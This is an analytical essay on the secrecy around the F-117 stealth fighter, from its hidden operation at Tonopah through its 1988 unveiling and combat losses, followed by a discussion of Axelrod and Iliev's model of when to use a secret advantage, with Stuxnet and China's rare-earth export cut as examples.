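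The F-117s went to Tonopah, an airfield on a government test range roughly 150 miles from Las Vegas. C-5 transport aircraft delivered each new one at night. The F-117s stayed in hangars during the day, while A-7s stood outside for Soviet satellites to photograph. Crews switched off the hangar lights before bringing an aircraft out, and pilots landed on an unlit field. Whitley recalled that they started work two hours after sunset and finished two hours before sunrise.

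He suspected that the Soviets had noticed something anyway. The base had double fences, searchlights and cameras, far more security than a few old attack aircraft needed. At one point Soviet satellites passed over three or four times a day for weeks, but the hangars were closed, so photographs could not show the shape of the aircraft inside.

About 2,500 people worked at Tonopah. Most of them flew there from Nellis on chartered airliners on Monday and flew home on Friday. Their families did not know where they went. In an emergency, a wife could phone a special number at Nellis and ask that her husband call home. Many people at Nellis could see the airliners and guess that they served something secret, but they said little about them.

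### What secrecy cost

Mahnken puts the cost of the new base at $200 million. Whitley remembered $300 million, and the Air Force's figure for all military construction in the programme was $295.4 million. At $42.6 million per F-117, this money would have bought about five to seven more aircraft.

Secrecy accounted for only part of this spending, since the aircraft would have needed hangars and their crews housing at any base. But the Air Force could have put an acknowledged aircraft on an ordinary base where people could live with their families. In 1990 it was planning to move the wing to such a base, Holloman in New Mexico. The move would also end the charter flights, on which passengers were by then making 22,000 trips a month.

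It is harder to say how much secrecy added to the price of each aircraft. Rich complained of "all kinds of inefficiencies" caused by tight security. Mahnken gives an estimate of 10 to 15 per cent, but for the B-2, a much larger programme. Northrop, which built it, had to expand its security-cleared workforce, track its classified documents, and set up separate computer networks and secure buildings. The F-117 probably had some of the same expenses, but there is no good reason to apply the same percentage to it.

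Secrecy also spared the programme some trouble. Whitley had to abandon several take-offs because of faults in the hydraulics or the flight computer, and no reporters were there to ridicule the aircraft. The programme moved quickly, and Rich says Lockheed made about $80 million on it and gave the Air Force $30 million worth of free improvements.

The rule about darkness reduced the time available for training. Under the schedule Whitley described, crews at Tonopah's latitude had about five hours a night for flying in midsummer and about ten in midwinter. After the Pentagon acknowledged the aircraft, crews could start at sunset and also fly by day. Even so, in 1990 pilots in the two operational squadrons flew the F-117 only 15 to 20 hours a month, and their total flying time was slightly below the average for the Air Force's tactical units. Pilots are unlikely to have flown more while the restrictions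 were in force.

The first pilots had no simulator and no two-seat version in which to fly with an instructor, so each made his first flight in the F-117 alone. Whitley made his at night. Colonel Tony Tolin, who commanded the wing in 1990, said a first flight was much easier "if you can see outside". The Air Force tried to reduce the risk by choosing very experienced pilots, most of them combat veterans.

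At first the Air Force had no simulator or two-seat F-117 for training pilots, partly because of secrecy and partly because it was in a hurry. It had begun forming a squadron before Lockheed had finished developing the aircraft. It later got a simulator, but in 1990, well after the unveiling, it still had no two-seat F-117.

The unit also did not get to practise with the rest of the Air Force in large exercises such as Red Flag, which simulates air combat, until after the unveiling. Welch admitted that he and his colleagues had had "a rather limited and myopic vision" of what the aircraft could do. They had planned to use it against a short list of very important targets, but it proved much more versatile in the 1991 war with Iraq. Because so few people were allowed to know about the F-117, fewer officers could have suggested other uses.

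During the week the crews slept all day behind blackout curtains and often worked twelve hours a night. Then they went home for two days and tried to live normally. Whitley said this put marriages "to a severe test". Pilots who left the programme had to sign a promise not to talk about it.

### The two fatal crashes

One F-117 pilot died on 11 July 1986 near Bakersfield, California, and another on 14 October 1987 over the Nevada ranges. Both crashes drew unwelcome attention to the unit. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the main cause of both was spatial disorientation, in which a pilot loses his sense of which way the aircraft is pointing or turning, and the layout of the cockpit instruments contributed. The published findings do not mention fatigue, although the pilots switched between day and night schedules every week.

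Pilots are more likely to become disoriented in the dark because they often cannot see the horizon. The F-117 was a night attack aircraft, so its pilots would have had to train at night even without the secrecy. But secrecy prevented them from first getting used to the aircraft by day. That may have made the accidents more likely, though the findings do not establish it.

The wing's commanders worried about fatigue. Tolin explained in 1990 that pilots flew only once on Monday nights and finished early, because nobody could be sure how well they had rested over the weekend. The crashes happened on a Friday and a Wednesday, so Monday's change of routine does not directly explain them, though pilots can also become more tired as a week of night work goes on.

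A third F-117 had crashed on take-off in 1982, before delivery, because Lockheed had wired two of the controls the wrong way round. The test pilot survived but spent seven months in hospital. With three accidents in nine years of flying, the aircraft had one of the best safety records in the Air Force.

### Libya, April 1986

Whitley recalled that the unit kept twelve aircraft ready for war, and that only the president or the defence secretary could send them. Libya seemed to offer an opportunity to use them. On 5 April 1986 a bomb in a West Berlin discotheque killed an American soldier and his girlfriend and injured more than 200 other people. The United States had intercepted messages linking Muammar Gaddafi's government to the attack. Four days after the bombing, President Reagan authorised an air strike.

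According to Rich, Weinberger ordered the squadron to prepare eight to twelve F-117s for an attack on Gaddafi's headquarters in Tripoli. They were to fly to the American east coast, rest overnight, then cross the Atlantic with tanker support and bomb at about three in the morning. Senior officers in Tactical Air Command told Weinberger that the aircraft was perfect for the job. He cancelled the F-117s' part in the attack less than an hour before they were due to leave Nevada, because he did not want to reveal the aircraft to the Soviets so soon. Rich thought Weinberger had made a mistake.

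The story appears in several other sources, but they add little independent support. Mahnken and Richelson both cite the same page of Rich's memoir for it. Defense Media Network also reports that the Air Force dropped plans to use the F-117, without giving a reason or a source. Endicott's *Raid on Libya*, an Air Force history, describes the planning in detail but never mentions the F-117.

Rich was in a position to hear about such a plan, but he had a professional interest in showing what his aircraft could have done. Some of his account of the raid is wrong. He wrote that carrier-based Navy aircraft carried it out, but Air Force F-111s from England attacked all three targets around Tripoli, including Gaddafi's compound. He also claimed that Libyan defences detected the attackers in time to warn Gaddafi. Endicott reports that an official in Malta did warn Libya at least half an hour beforehand,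 but the streetlights in Tripoli were still on when the F-111s arrived.

Despite these mistakes, Rich may be right about Weinberger. The plan is plausible, since by 1986 Lockheed had delivered enough aircraft for it and the unit existed to carry out this sort of attack. Rich's explanation for the cancellation is less certain. Weinberger may have had other reasons, such as doubts about sending an aircraft with no combat record across an ocean when the F-111 crews in England already trained for precise night attacks.

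France and Spain would not let the F-111s cross their territory, so the crews flew around by Gibraltar. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *El Dorado Canyon* gives the round trip as 6,400 miles and 13 hours, with eight to twelve refuellings for each aircraft. Twenty-four F-111s took off from Lakenheath. Six of them, the spares, turned back early, leaving eighteen to attack.

| Target near Tripoli | F-111s sent | F-111s that bombed | Result |
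|---|---|---|---|
| Bab al-Aziziyah barracks, with Gaddafi's compound | 9 | 3 | Two damaged the compound; one dropped its bombs near the French embassy |
| Sidi Bilal training camp | 3 | 3 | Badly damaged buildings and sank or wrecked small training boats |
| Military side of the airport | 6 | 5 | Destroyed or badly damaged five transport aircraft |

Navy aircraft attacked two more targets at Benghazi. The Americans lost one F-111, which crashed into the sea before reaching the barracks, killing its crew, Captains Fernando Ribas-Dominicci and Paul Lorence. The bombs near the French embassy fell a mile and a half from their target. The US government expressed regret for the innocent people who died, but said that falling Libyan missiles and shells had caused much of the damage.

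The F-117 might have done better, as Rich was sure it would have. But apart from the aircraft that crashed, the attack on the barracks went badly mainly because of faulty equipment, crew mistakes and strict rules about when to turn back. One crew went the wrong way after refuelling, another turned back over the sea, and three more gave up near the target because their equipment had failed. After such a long flight, F-117s could also have had faults, or their pilots could have made mistakes. Richelson cites congressional auditors who estimated that between 41 and 60 per cent of the F-117's bombs hit in the 1991 war, well below the 80 per cent the Pentagon had claimed.

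If Rich was right about the motive, Weinberger gave up a better chance of destroying one compound to keep the F-117 a surprise for a war with the Soviet Union. That choice was defensible, because an aircraft shot down over Tripoli could have given Soviet engineers its panels and coatings to examine, and a successful raid would have made them look much harder for an explanation. But the Pentagon acknowledged the F-117 just two and a half years later, before the aircraft had been used in combat.

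### The reported plan for Lebanon, 1983

According to another story, the Air Force prepared F-117s for a strike in Lebanon in late 1983, after a suicide bomber destroyed the US Marine barracks in Beirut on 23 October and killed 241 American servicemen. The F-117 unit became operational on 26 October, so its pilots would have had to plan a raid almost immediately, with ten aircraft that had never been in combat.

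The United States considered retaliation. Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 080* mentions a series of strikes on terrorist targets in Lebanon that were never carried out. An intelligence officer in the air wing of the carrier *Eisenhower* was to brief the crews. This account confirms that an attack was planned, but not that any plan included the F-117, so the story that the aircraft was to take part should count as unverified. Even if the story is true, secrecy may not have been the reason for holding the F-117 back, since the Navy's strikes did not go ahead either.

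### The aircraft as a deterrent

Gaddafi did not know the F-117 existed, so he could not consider it when deciding how far to provoke the United States. Mahnken warns that a government unaware of its rival's secret weapons may become overconfident and risk a war it would otherwise have avoided.

Secrecy weakened deterrence less in Moscow, because the Soviets had known since the 1970s that the Americans were working on stealth. Mahnken reports that after the F-117 entered service, the Soviet military increased its air defence budget by 8 per cent a year. This increase is hard to attribute to the F-117 itself, since Moscow also knew that a stealth bomber was coming. Weinberger wrote openly in January 1987 that stealth promised to make much of the Soviet air defence system obsolete. He could threaten the Soviets with the technology while concealing that the United States already had a squadron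 ready to fly.

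## How the stealth fighter became known

By the time Weinberger boasted about stealth in January 1987, readers of the trade press had known of it for more than eleven years. In June 1975 *Aviation Week* reported that the Pentagon's research agency was paying Northrop, Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas to design a fighter or attack aircraft that could escape radar. According to Mahnken, later articles covered the contest between Lockheed and Northrop, Lockheed's contract for the Have Blue test aircraft and the first Have Blue flights, though without much detail.

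A Soviet air-defence officer who read these articles would have known that the Americans were trying to build such an aircraft, but not whether it worked, what it looked like or which radars could still detect it. Over the next thirteen years, American officials and journalists confirmed much more about the aircraft's existence but revealed little that would have helped him shoot one down.

### The leaks of 1980

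The Pentagon made even the existence of the stealth programme secret in 1977, when its engineers realised how far they could take the technology. William Perry, its head of research, predicted that the secret would be out within two years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Two Decades of Stealth* (2001).

The secret lasted about three years, partly because Benjamin Schemmer, editor of the *Armed Forces Journal*, held back an article on stealth at the Pentagon's request. He had written the fairly detailed article in June 1978 from unclassified sources. This account comes from *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (1981), a report by a House Armed Services subcommittee that investigated what happened next.

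On 28 June 1980 the *Washington Post* described a secret new bomber that was "invisible to enemy radar". Perry and the admiral responsible for security policy decided to ignore the article and hope nobody followed it up. But Perry warned Harold Brown, the defence secretary, that they could not hide the programme much longer. Spending on it had grown perhaps a hundredfold since the start, and more officials, contractors and members of Congress had to know about it. He thought a controlled announcement would be better than a series of leaks.

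In the second week of August, *Aviation Week*, the *Washington Post* and ABC television ran stories about stealth. On 20 August Perry briefed the House Armed Services Committee and reminded its members that absolute secrecy was essential. That evening ABC broadcast several minutes on the subject, with charts and drawings. One member complained that television viewers had received clearer information than the committee.

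Two days later Brown and Perry held a news conference. Brown announced that the United States could build aircraft that existing air defences could not successfully intercept, and that it had demonstrated the technology. Perry added that several different vehicles had flown. He then said the Pentagon would continue to keep secret the techniques, how well each one worked, and the characteristics, funding and schedules of particular aircraft. In Air Force Magazine's transcript, *Pentagon News Conference* (1980), Brown also refuses to name the contractors, because doing so would show people seeking more information where to look.

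One reporter objected that it could hardly have been a secret, since newspapers had used an official arms-control document to write about an invisible bomber in March 1979. Brown replied, "Then why are you all here?"

It was a good answer, because the reporters had come for official confirmation that the technology worked. They asked mostly about bombers, and neither man mentioned that the Air Force had ordered the F-117 almost two years earlier. The plane first flew ten months later.

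### The election dispute

Ronald Reagan, the Republican candidate for president, was attacking Jimmy Carter for cancelling the B-1 bomber in 1977. A new aircraft that could evade Soviet radar gave Carter a useful reply. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stealth* noted that the leaks had come at the time of the Democratic convention. John Rhodes, the Republican leader in the House, called them "a shocking case of our defense secrets being revealed for political advantage". Reagan's allies said that the leaks had given the Soviets as much as ten years' warning, according to The Press' *F.B.I. probe of leak* (1980).

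Elmo Zumwalt, a former head of the US Navy, testified that sources in the Pentagon and the White House had told him Carter himself decided to leak the information so that officials would have an excuse to announce more. Carter denied in writing that he or his staff had leaked anything, but said he had approved the news conference. The subcommittee could not establish who was right.

Brown said he had considered three ways of responding to the leaks. He could say nothing, but he thought reporters would take his silence as confirmation and compete for further details. He could try to discredit the story, but he thought it wrong to deceive the public and did not believe it would work. He chose to create what he called a "firebreak" by admitting what the Soviets had already read and setting stricter rules for everything else.

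General Richard Ellis, who commanded the American bomber force, had wanted the story discredited. He said giving the Soviets years of warning would "sound the death knell" of a new system. The subcommittee also rejected Brown's explanation. It thought the news conference only drew more attention to stealth, and that official confirmation was much more useful to Soviet planners than rumours, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Conclusion on 'Stealth' disclosure* reported.

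Some of what officials did is hard to explain as damage limitation. On 18 August, four days before the news conference, Perry telephoned Schemmer and offered him new information about stealth. Schemmer thought it would be irresponsible to publish it, but Perry urged him to do so and seemed anxious to have the article out by 21 August. The article, in the Armed Forces Journal, reported that the United States had been test-flying several versions of stealth aircraft since early 1978. The Pentagon did not ask for an investigation of the August leaks until 26 August, the day before the subcommittee's hearings began.

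But Perry had recommended preparing for an announcement before the worst leaks, for reasons unrelated to the election. Brown may well have wanted both to protect the details and to help Carter. The subcommittee had a point that confirming the program could help the Soviets, since a government deciding whether to spend a decade on new radars needs to know that the threat is real. But the subcommittee did not show that Brown had told them how to build those radars.

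### False drawings and real wreckage

In the early 1980s, newspapers and professional journals printed drawings of what the secret aircraft might look like. A *New York Times* report of May 1983 described a stealth bomber with V-shaped delta wings and special paint, and mentioned a stealth fighter. In 1986 the model company Testor's sold a plastic kit of the "F-19 Stealth Fighter", but the name was wrong and the kit looked little like the F-117.

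Anyone who bought the model kit learned that Americans widely believed a stealth fighter existed, and that belief was correct. But an engineer could not have used the kit to calculate the real aircraft's radar echo. Mahnken does not suggest that the Air Force planted the design, and it had no need to, because journalists and model-makers were already guessing at what the aircraft looked like.

The fatal crash near Bakersfield in July 1986 could have given people outside the programme more than guesses about the aircraft. The Air Force put armed guards around the site, closed the airspace above it and spent a month removing wreckage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Risking Its Hard-Won Stealth Secrets in Gulf War*. It also brought in debris from a publicly known type of aircraft to mislead anyone who searched the site later, according to Small Wars Journal's *Stealth Aircraft in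 War* (2026).

These precautions kept the aircraft's materials and shape secret, but local people could tell from them that something important had crashed. The 1987 crash was on the Nevada ranges, where the Air Force could control access more easily. The Pentagon did not publicly acknowledge that either aircraft was an F-117 until 1988.

### The announcement of 10 November 1988

Dan Howard, the Pentagon's spokesman, acknowledged the F-117 two days after the 1988 presidential election. Reagan's officials had accused Carter of using stealth technology to win votes, and Mahnken says they delayed their own announcement to avoid the same charge.

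Howard's main reason was training. The Air Force wanted to fly the F-117 by day so that it could fit the squadrons into other units' war plans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Jet Unveiled; It's Been Flying 5 Years* (1988), and once daytime flights began, somebody would soon see the plane. Unnamed officials told the newspaper that another reason was the Air Force's plan to show its B-2 stealth bomber to the public on 22 November.

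Howard released a photograph and confirmed three crashes, including the one before delivery. He was as careful about the details as Brown had been.

| | Brown and Perry, August 1980 | Howard, November 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| What existed | Stealth technology that worked, with test flights of several vehicles | An operational stealth fighter |
| Appearance | Secret | One grainy photograph |
| Dates | Secret | First flight in June 1981; operational in October 1983 |
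| Numbers | Secret | 59 ordered, 52 delivered |
| Cost | Secret | Secret |
| Materials and performance | Secret | Secret |

The *Los Angeles Times* called the aircraft "a poorly kept secret". *Air & Space Forces Magazine* says that security had succeeded far beyond what anyone involved expected. Both descriptions are fair, because by 1988 most people who followed military aviation believed that a stealth fighter existed but did not know what it looked like. The photograph showed that the popular drawings were wrong.

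The photograph was probably the most useful information the Pentagon had yet given Soviet engineers. They could see the flat panels, connect them with the published mathematics and start to work out where the radar energy went, but they still had to guess the exact angles and the coatings.

### What the Soviets knew

In a memo of 1 August 1988, three months before the unveiling, the CIA summed up what Soviet specialists had learned from the Western press. It said they used articles to develop similar aircraft, guide research on defences, and decide what their spies should look for. Most of the articles repeated well-established techniques from technical journals and books. Reporters also mixed facts with their own analysis, which spread false rumours. The CIA thought the strict limits on access to the programmes had reduced the amount and quality of militarily significant reporting.

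One journalist, Bill Sweetman, accounted for 40 per cent of the references to the Western press in Soviet writing on stealth, according to The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*. But the CIA had no way of measuring how much Soviet authors learned.

Soviet intelligence also wanted information that newspapers could not supply. In 1981 the FBI discovered that an engineer at Hughes had sold the Soviets information about the B-2's radar, which was designed to be hard to detect. In 1984 the FBI arrested a Northrop engineer for trying to sell B-2 secrets. Neither case concerned the F-117, but both show why the Pentagon cared more about drawings and test results than about rumours of a secret aircraft.

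The CIA concluded that the Soviets probably understood American stealth well, thanks to stolen or purchased technology, their own research and the press. It thought they might even have reached the prototype stage with their own stealth aircraft. The Soviet Union collapsed three years later, and according to the *National Interest*, Sukhoi did not unveil a Russian stealth fighter prototype until 2009. The collapse also stalled the work, so the delay does not prove the CIA wrong.

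### How Washington judged its lead

To judge how long their advantage would last, the Americans needed to know what radars the Soviets were developing as well as how the F-117 performed in tests. Adolf Tolkachev, an electronics engineer at the Soviet radar design bureau Phazotron, could tell them about the radars. He spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985. Mahnken considers him a particularly important source on Soviet work against stealth, but also refers readers to a sceptical article on the case by Benjamin Fischer.

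American analysts combined such reports with what they knew about Soviet weapons development. A new Soviet system took about ten years to go from the start of development to deployment, so if the Soviets had not yet begun a suitable programme, they were unlikely to have the finished weapon within the decade. In a February 1984 report, the CIA applied this reasoning to Soviet stealth aircraft. It was certain that the Soviets had had no such programme in the 1970s, and judged that one started since then would probably not produce anything ready for service before the 1990s. Mahnken thinks the report likely drew on Tolkachev's information, but he has no proof.

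The following year American intelligence agencies applied the same kind of analysis to Soviet defences in a 30-page estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Stealth* (1985), which forecast that stealth aircraft would keep their advantage for at least another decade. The Soviet weaknesses behind that forecast, such as slow weapons development, would have remained even if the Pentagon had admitted that it had a squadron of F-117s.

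### Did stealth make the Soviets spend more?

Mahnken says that Soviet spending on air defence rose by 8 per cent a year after the F-117 entered service, and that the money went on new radars, missiles and interceptors. He takes the figure from a history of stealth by Peter Westwick. It looks large beside an earlier CIA forecast, based on research from 1979 and 1980, that total Soviet defence spending might grow by as much as 4 per cent a year.

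But the CIA's forecast also described new missiles and interceptors that the Soviets were already testing or deploying, with radars that could follow low-flying targets. The Soviets needed these against cruise missiles and the B-1, a bomber designed to fly in very low, which Reagan revived in 1981. They had also been spending about 15 per cent of their military budget on air defence for years. Stealth may have persuaded them to spend more, but the 8 per cent figure does not measure how much of the increase it caused. The increase would have come at much the same time if they had been worried mainly about the B-1.

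If stealth did cause some of the increase, the Soviets probably wasted part of the money, because they could not design equipment specifically against an aircraft whose shape and materials they did not know. In that case the Americans gained from letting the Soviets know that stealth worked while hiding how it worked.

### Panama and Iraq

The F-117 first dropped bombs in combat on 20 December 1989, when the United States invaded Panama. Two F-117s attacked the Rio Hato airfield before American Rangers parachuted in. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, asked General Colin Powell, "Why the hell do you want to use the 117?" Powell answered that the commanders had asked for it. According to the *Small Wars Journal*, they wanted a heavy bomb load and the greatest possible shock, and had first considered Apache helicopters and F-111s.

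The attack at Rio Hato didn't require a stealth aircraft. The journal mentions ZPU-4 anti-aircraft guns there, heavy machine guns that a crew can aim by eye, so Panama showed little about how the F-117 would perform against radar. It did show how much more willing the Pentagon had become to use the aircraft since 1986, when Weinberger reportedly held it back from Libya. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* says he also rejected plans to use it in Grenada in October 1983. That invasion began on the 25th, a day before the unit became operational, which would have been a simpler reason to refuse.

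Iraq had much stronger defences. Ten F-117s attacked Baghdad's air defences and command centres on the first night of the 1991 war, after American helicopters had destroyed some of the early-warning radars. By February, F-117s had flown nearly 1,000 bombing missions, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

A crash would now have given the Iraqis wreckage to study. The Air Force had not fitted the aircraft with a self-destruct charge, because that would have endangered the pilot. Lieutenant General Thomas Ferguson, who was in charge of aircraft development, suggested that other aircraft might bomb the wreckage. Pilots did not know how visible the F-117 was to different radars, since planners kept those figures in computers far from the front. A captured pilot could still have revealed its speed, range and payload.

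Eugene Gritton, of the research organisation RAND, said Iraq would struggle to copy the F-117 even from wreckage. Other experts warned that a more advanced country could find ways to defeat the aircraft by examining its materials and construction. Gritton thought the risk was worth taking because American companies were already developing better aircraft.

No F-117 was lost in the war. Ten years later, *Air & Space Forces Magazine* called the aircraft "the star of the 1991 Gulf War" and said it had routinely destroyed Baghdad's most heavily defended targets. But in a 1997 review, congressional auditors at the General Accounting Office put its hit rate well below the Pentagon's figure.

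The auditors' figure is a good reason to distrust the Air Force's account of the damage. It is weak evidence about whether Iraqi radar could find the F-117, since a pilot can miss his target without being detected. The lack of losses is better evidence that the aircraft was hard to shoot down, but it also helped that F-117s attacked at night and that the Iraqis had lost some of their radars before the first bombs fell on Baghdad.

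### The loss over Serbia

In March 1999, on the fourth night of NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, a Serbian battery shot down an F-117 near Belgrade with SA-3 missiles. The pilot ejected and was soon rescued.

American officers told *Air & Space Forces Magazine* that they had made the F-117 too predictable. NATO restricted its routes, and reporters and Serbian spies watched aircraft leave their base at Aviano in Italy. The Serbs could therefore estimate where an F-117 would be. A battery that the Americans had not located then briefly detected one on radar when the pilot opened the bomb doors. The Serbs may have guided the missile by eye.

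General John Jumper, head of Air Combat Command, called the shootdown "a lucky shot". Mahnken agrees that luck played a part but gives the Serbs more credit for adapting to American tactics, and blames poor planning by overconfident American forces. On either account, the battery could hit the F-117 without having its blueprints, but it had to know where to look, and the aircraft's routes and departure times gave it a good idea.

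The Serbs put some of the wreckage in a Belgrade museum. Mahnken writes that Russian scientists reportedly used the pieces they received to improve air defences against stealth. He cites a 2001 *Aviation Week* report that the Russians had admitted testing the F-117.

Jumper and John Somerlot, a stealth expert at Lockheed Martin, both played down the damage. Somerlot argued that a piece of absorbent material would not teach anyone to design, build and maintain a whole aircraft. That may be true, but the material could still help someone develop countermeasures, because a laboratory can measure which radar frequencies a coating absorbs badly without knowing how to manufacture it.

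The Air Force had reasons to sound calm about the loss, but it also kept sending F-117s and B-2s against well-defended targets. Its maintenance chief for the F-117 said that nobody had ordered changes to the aircraft because of the loss. Stealth aircraft did sometimes work alongside others that jammed enemy radars. Jumper insisted that they did not need this help, although the pilots were glad of it.

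### Would earlier disclosure have cost much?

The first F-117 lost in combat was shot down a little over ten years after the Pentagon announced the aircraft, which suggests that earlier disclosure would have done little harm. Moscow had known since 1980 that stealth worked, and American intelligence still expected Soviet defences to need at least another decade to counter it. Predictable flying contributed more to the loss than anything the Pentagon had announced. Meanwhile, secrecy restricted training and kept the F-117 out of joint exercises for five years.

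But those ten years are a poor test of what the Soviets could have done, because the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, three years after the photograph appeared, and the F-117 never fought the defences it was built to beat. Iraq and Serbia used older Soviet equipment and could not have developed a new generation of radars themselves. If the Pentagon had published the photograph in October 1983, Soviet engineers could have studied it for eight years before the breakup. By the CIA's ten-year rule, they might have had a countermeasure by about 1993 instead of 1998.

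The Pentagon could probably have announced in 1983 that it had a stealth squadron, without showing the aircraft, and given the Soviets little they could use against it in the long run. It would have lost some of the surprise that General Welch valued for the first night of a war, but the announcement might have made a government such as Gaddafi's more cautious.

Announcing the aircraft without a photograph would not have solved the training problem. Pilots needed to fly by day and practise with other units, and people would then have seen and photographed the aircraft. The Air Force had about ten of them in 1983 and 52 of the 59 it had ordered by November 1988, so the need for better training had become a stronger reason to show them.

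## When to use a secret advantage

A defence secretary deciding whether to send a secret aircraft into action knows today's opportunity but not later ones. A commander who knows of a convoy only from a decrypt is in the same position. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) treats these as one problem. Cracked codes, spies, double agents and new weapons can all surprise an opponent, but using one may reveal it. The holder should therefore save it while the stakes are low and risk it when they are high enough.

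A holder who follows this advice can easily mislead an opponent. The opponent may have predicted the holder's actions correctly for years, but mostly when the holder had little reason to deceive him. Axelrod concluded that leaders may be most overconfident about their opponents just when the stakes become large. He also thought that better means of observation might create more opportunities for deception. The A-7s that the US Air Force left outside at Tonopah may be an example, since they could mislead only someone who had satellites and trusted the pictures.

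### The model

Axelrod and Iliev (2014) turned this advice into a short calculation in *Timing of cyber conflict*. They considered a government that can exploit a flaw in a rival's computers to spy or do damage. Each year the government learns what is at stake and decides whether to act. It knows how often large and small stakes tend to occur, but not what the stakes will be next year.

The roll of a die can represent the stakes on each occasion. A holder who acts only on a 5 or a 6 gains an average of 5.5 per use but passes up two-thirds of the rolls. Acting on every roll lowers the average gain to 3.5 per use, and the holder will probably lose the secret sooner.

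The calculation uses these quantities:

- P is persistence, the chance that an unused secret lasts another period.
- S is survival after use, the same chance if the holder uses it now. (Axelrod and Iliev call this "Stealth", which has nothing to do with aircraft.)
- w is the discount rate. If w is 0.9, a gain next year counts for 90 per cent of the same gain today.
- T is the threshold, the lowest stakes at which the holder will act.
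- p is the chance that the stakes reach T, and G is their average when they do.
- V is the value of holding the secret.

In any period, the stakes reach T with probability p. The holder then gains G on average and keeps the secret with probability S. Otherwise the holder gains nothing and keeps the secret with probability P. A secret that still works next period is again worth V, discounted by w. So

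V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

Moving every term that contains V to the left gives

V(1 − wP + wp(P − S)) = pG

and so

V = pG / (1 − wP + wp(P − S))

Axelrod and Iliev calculate V for each possible threshold and choose the threshold with the highest value. The same answer follows from comparing the two choices directly. A holder who acts when the stakes are s can expect s + wSV, while one who waits can expect wPV. Acting is at least as good when s reaches

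T = w(P − S)V

Here P − S is the extra risk of losing the secret by using it, and V is what the holder would lose.

A high P and a high S both make a secret more valuable, but a high P favors waiting to use it, while a high S favors using it sooner. In the die example, suppose w is 0.9 and S is half of P. If P is 0.1, the holder should act on any roll, because the secret will probably stop working by next year anyway. If P is 0.8, the holder should wait for at least a 3, and if P is 1, for at least a 4. But if P and S are both 0.8, using the secret adds no risk, so the holder should again act on any roll.

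Rare but very large stakes also make it worth waiting longer. Axelrod and Iliev replace the payoffs of 1 to 6 with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 to represent a world where a few crises matter far more than everything else. With P at 0.8 and S at 0.4, a holder who would have acted on a roll of 3 should now wait for at least a 4.

### Three secrets compared

The next example uses invented figures. The stakes are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and w is 0.95. Then p = 1 − T and G = (1 + T)/2. Putting these into the two formulas gives

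T = k − √(k² − 1), where k = 1 + (1 − wP) / (w(P − S))

For a secret with P = 0.95 and S = 0.5, k is about 1.23, T about 0.52 and V about 1.21. The last two columns of the table give the average numbers of opportunities the holder uses and passes up before the secret fails.

| Secret | P | S | T | V | Used | Passed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lasting, without cover | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 1.21 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
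| Long-lasting, with cover | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 3.55 | 9.1 | 1.8 |
| Short-lived, without cover | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

Without cover, the holder of a long-lasting secret should pass up slightly more than half of its opportunities. If it used the secret every time, V would fall from 1.21 to 0.95. Waiting for the best tenth of opportunities would lower V further, to 0.68, because the secret would often be lost for some other reason before one came along. If Weinberger did keep the F-117 out of the Libyan raid to save it for a war with the Soviet Union, his decision depended on how likely he thought that war was while the aircraft was still a surprise.

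Cover nearly triples the value of the same secret. It lets the holder use about five in six opportunities, and the holder would still gain overall if arranging the cover used up as much value, over the life of the secret, as two of the best possible opportunities provide. This helps to explain why the Allies flew so many reconnaissance missions to protect Ultra.

The holder with cover uses its secret five times as often as the one without, but passes up about as many opportunities in total because its secret lasts much longer. Even a complete list of the attacks that the Allies called off to protect Ultra would therefore be a poor measure of how much they lost by keeping it secret.

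Using the short-lived secret is as risky as using the long-lasting one without cover. But the holder of the short-lived secret should act on four out of five opportunities, because the secret won't last long even if they wait.

Moderate mistakes about S do not reduce the secret's value much. If the holder has good cover but does not trust it, and so sets the threshold at 0.52 instead of 0.17, the secret is worth 3.05 instead of 3.55, a loss of 14 per cent. A holder who trusts cover that does not work gets 1.07 instead of 1.21, a loss of 11 per cent.

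Other mistakes could do much more harm. In the model, the holder always knows the current stakes and whether the secret still works. The British and American navies did not always know whether their own secrets were safe, and went on using Naval Cypher No. 3 for months after the Germans had broken it. Axelrod and Iliev also assume that each year's stakes are independent of the last year's, though they note that this may be wrong over short periods. In a war, a crisis one week makes another more likely the next, which is a reason to keep something in reserve even when the stakes are already high.

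### Real decisions

Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to several real cases, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It sped up some of the machines in short bursts while the control panel showed nothing unusual, and it went undetected for 17 months. The worm relied on four zero-day exploits, which use software flaws still unknown to the people who could fix them. Axelrod and Iliev reasoned that a weapon that relied on four such exploits probably had low persistence, so its owners were right to use it quickly.

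Their own figures cast some doubt on this. They cite research showing that other people independently found only 3 to 5 per cent of known flaws in two web browsers within three years. If Stuxnet's four flaws were equally hard to find, the chance that all four would remain undiscovered for three years was between 81 and 89 per cent. Iran could have changed its equipment in the meantime. But the high stakes are enough to explain the early attack, since delaying the nuclear programme was worth much more before Iran could build a bomb than afterwards.

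They think China acted too soon in 2010, when it stopped rare earth exports to free one man, the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. Japan had detained him after a collision near some disputed islands. Manufacturers need rare earths for electronics and cars, and China controlled 97 per cent of world exports, a resource with high P and low S. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again.

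This criticism is persuasive, though easier to make in hindsight. A general weakness of the case studies is that nobody can measure the stakes independently. Axelrod and Iliev attribute Iran's apparently hasty attack on the computers of the oil company Saudi Aramco to a pressing need to show that Iran was not passive, but one could explain almost any early attack that way. The model is more useful for checking a holder's reasoning, because an official who wants to wait has to say why he expects the secret to last and what better opportunity he has in mind.

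It also implies that holders will act sooner, and for smaller gains, when more people look for the same secret. Governments and companies pay for zero-day exploits, sometimes more than $100,000 each, which encourages others to search for them. Any one exploit is then more likely to be found and fixed before its holder uses it, which lowers P and therefore the threshold.

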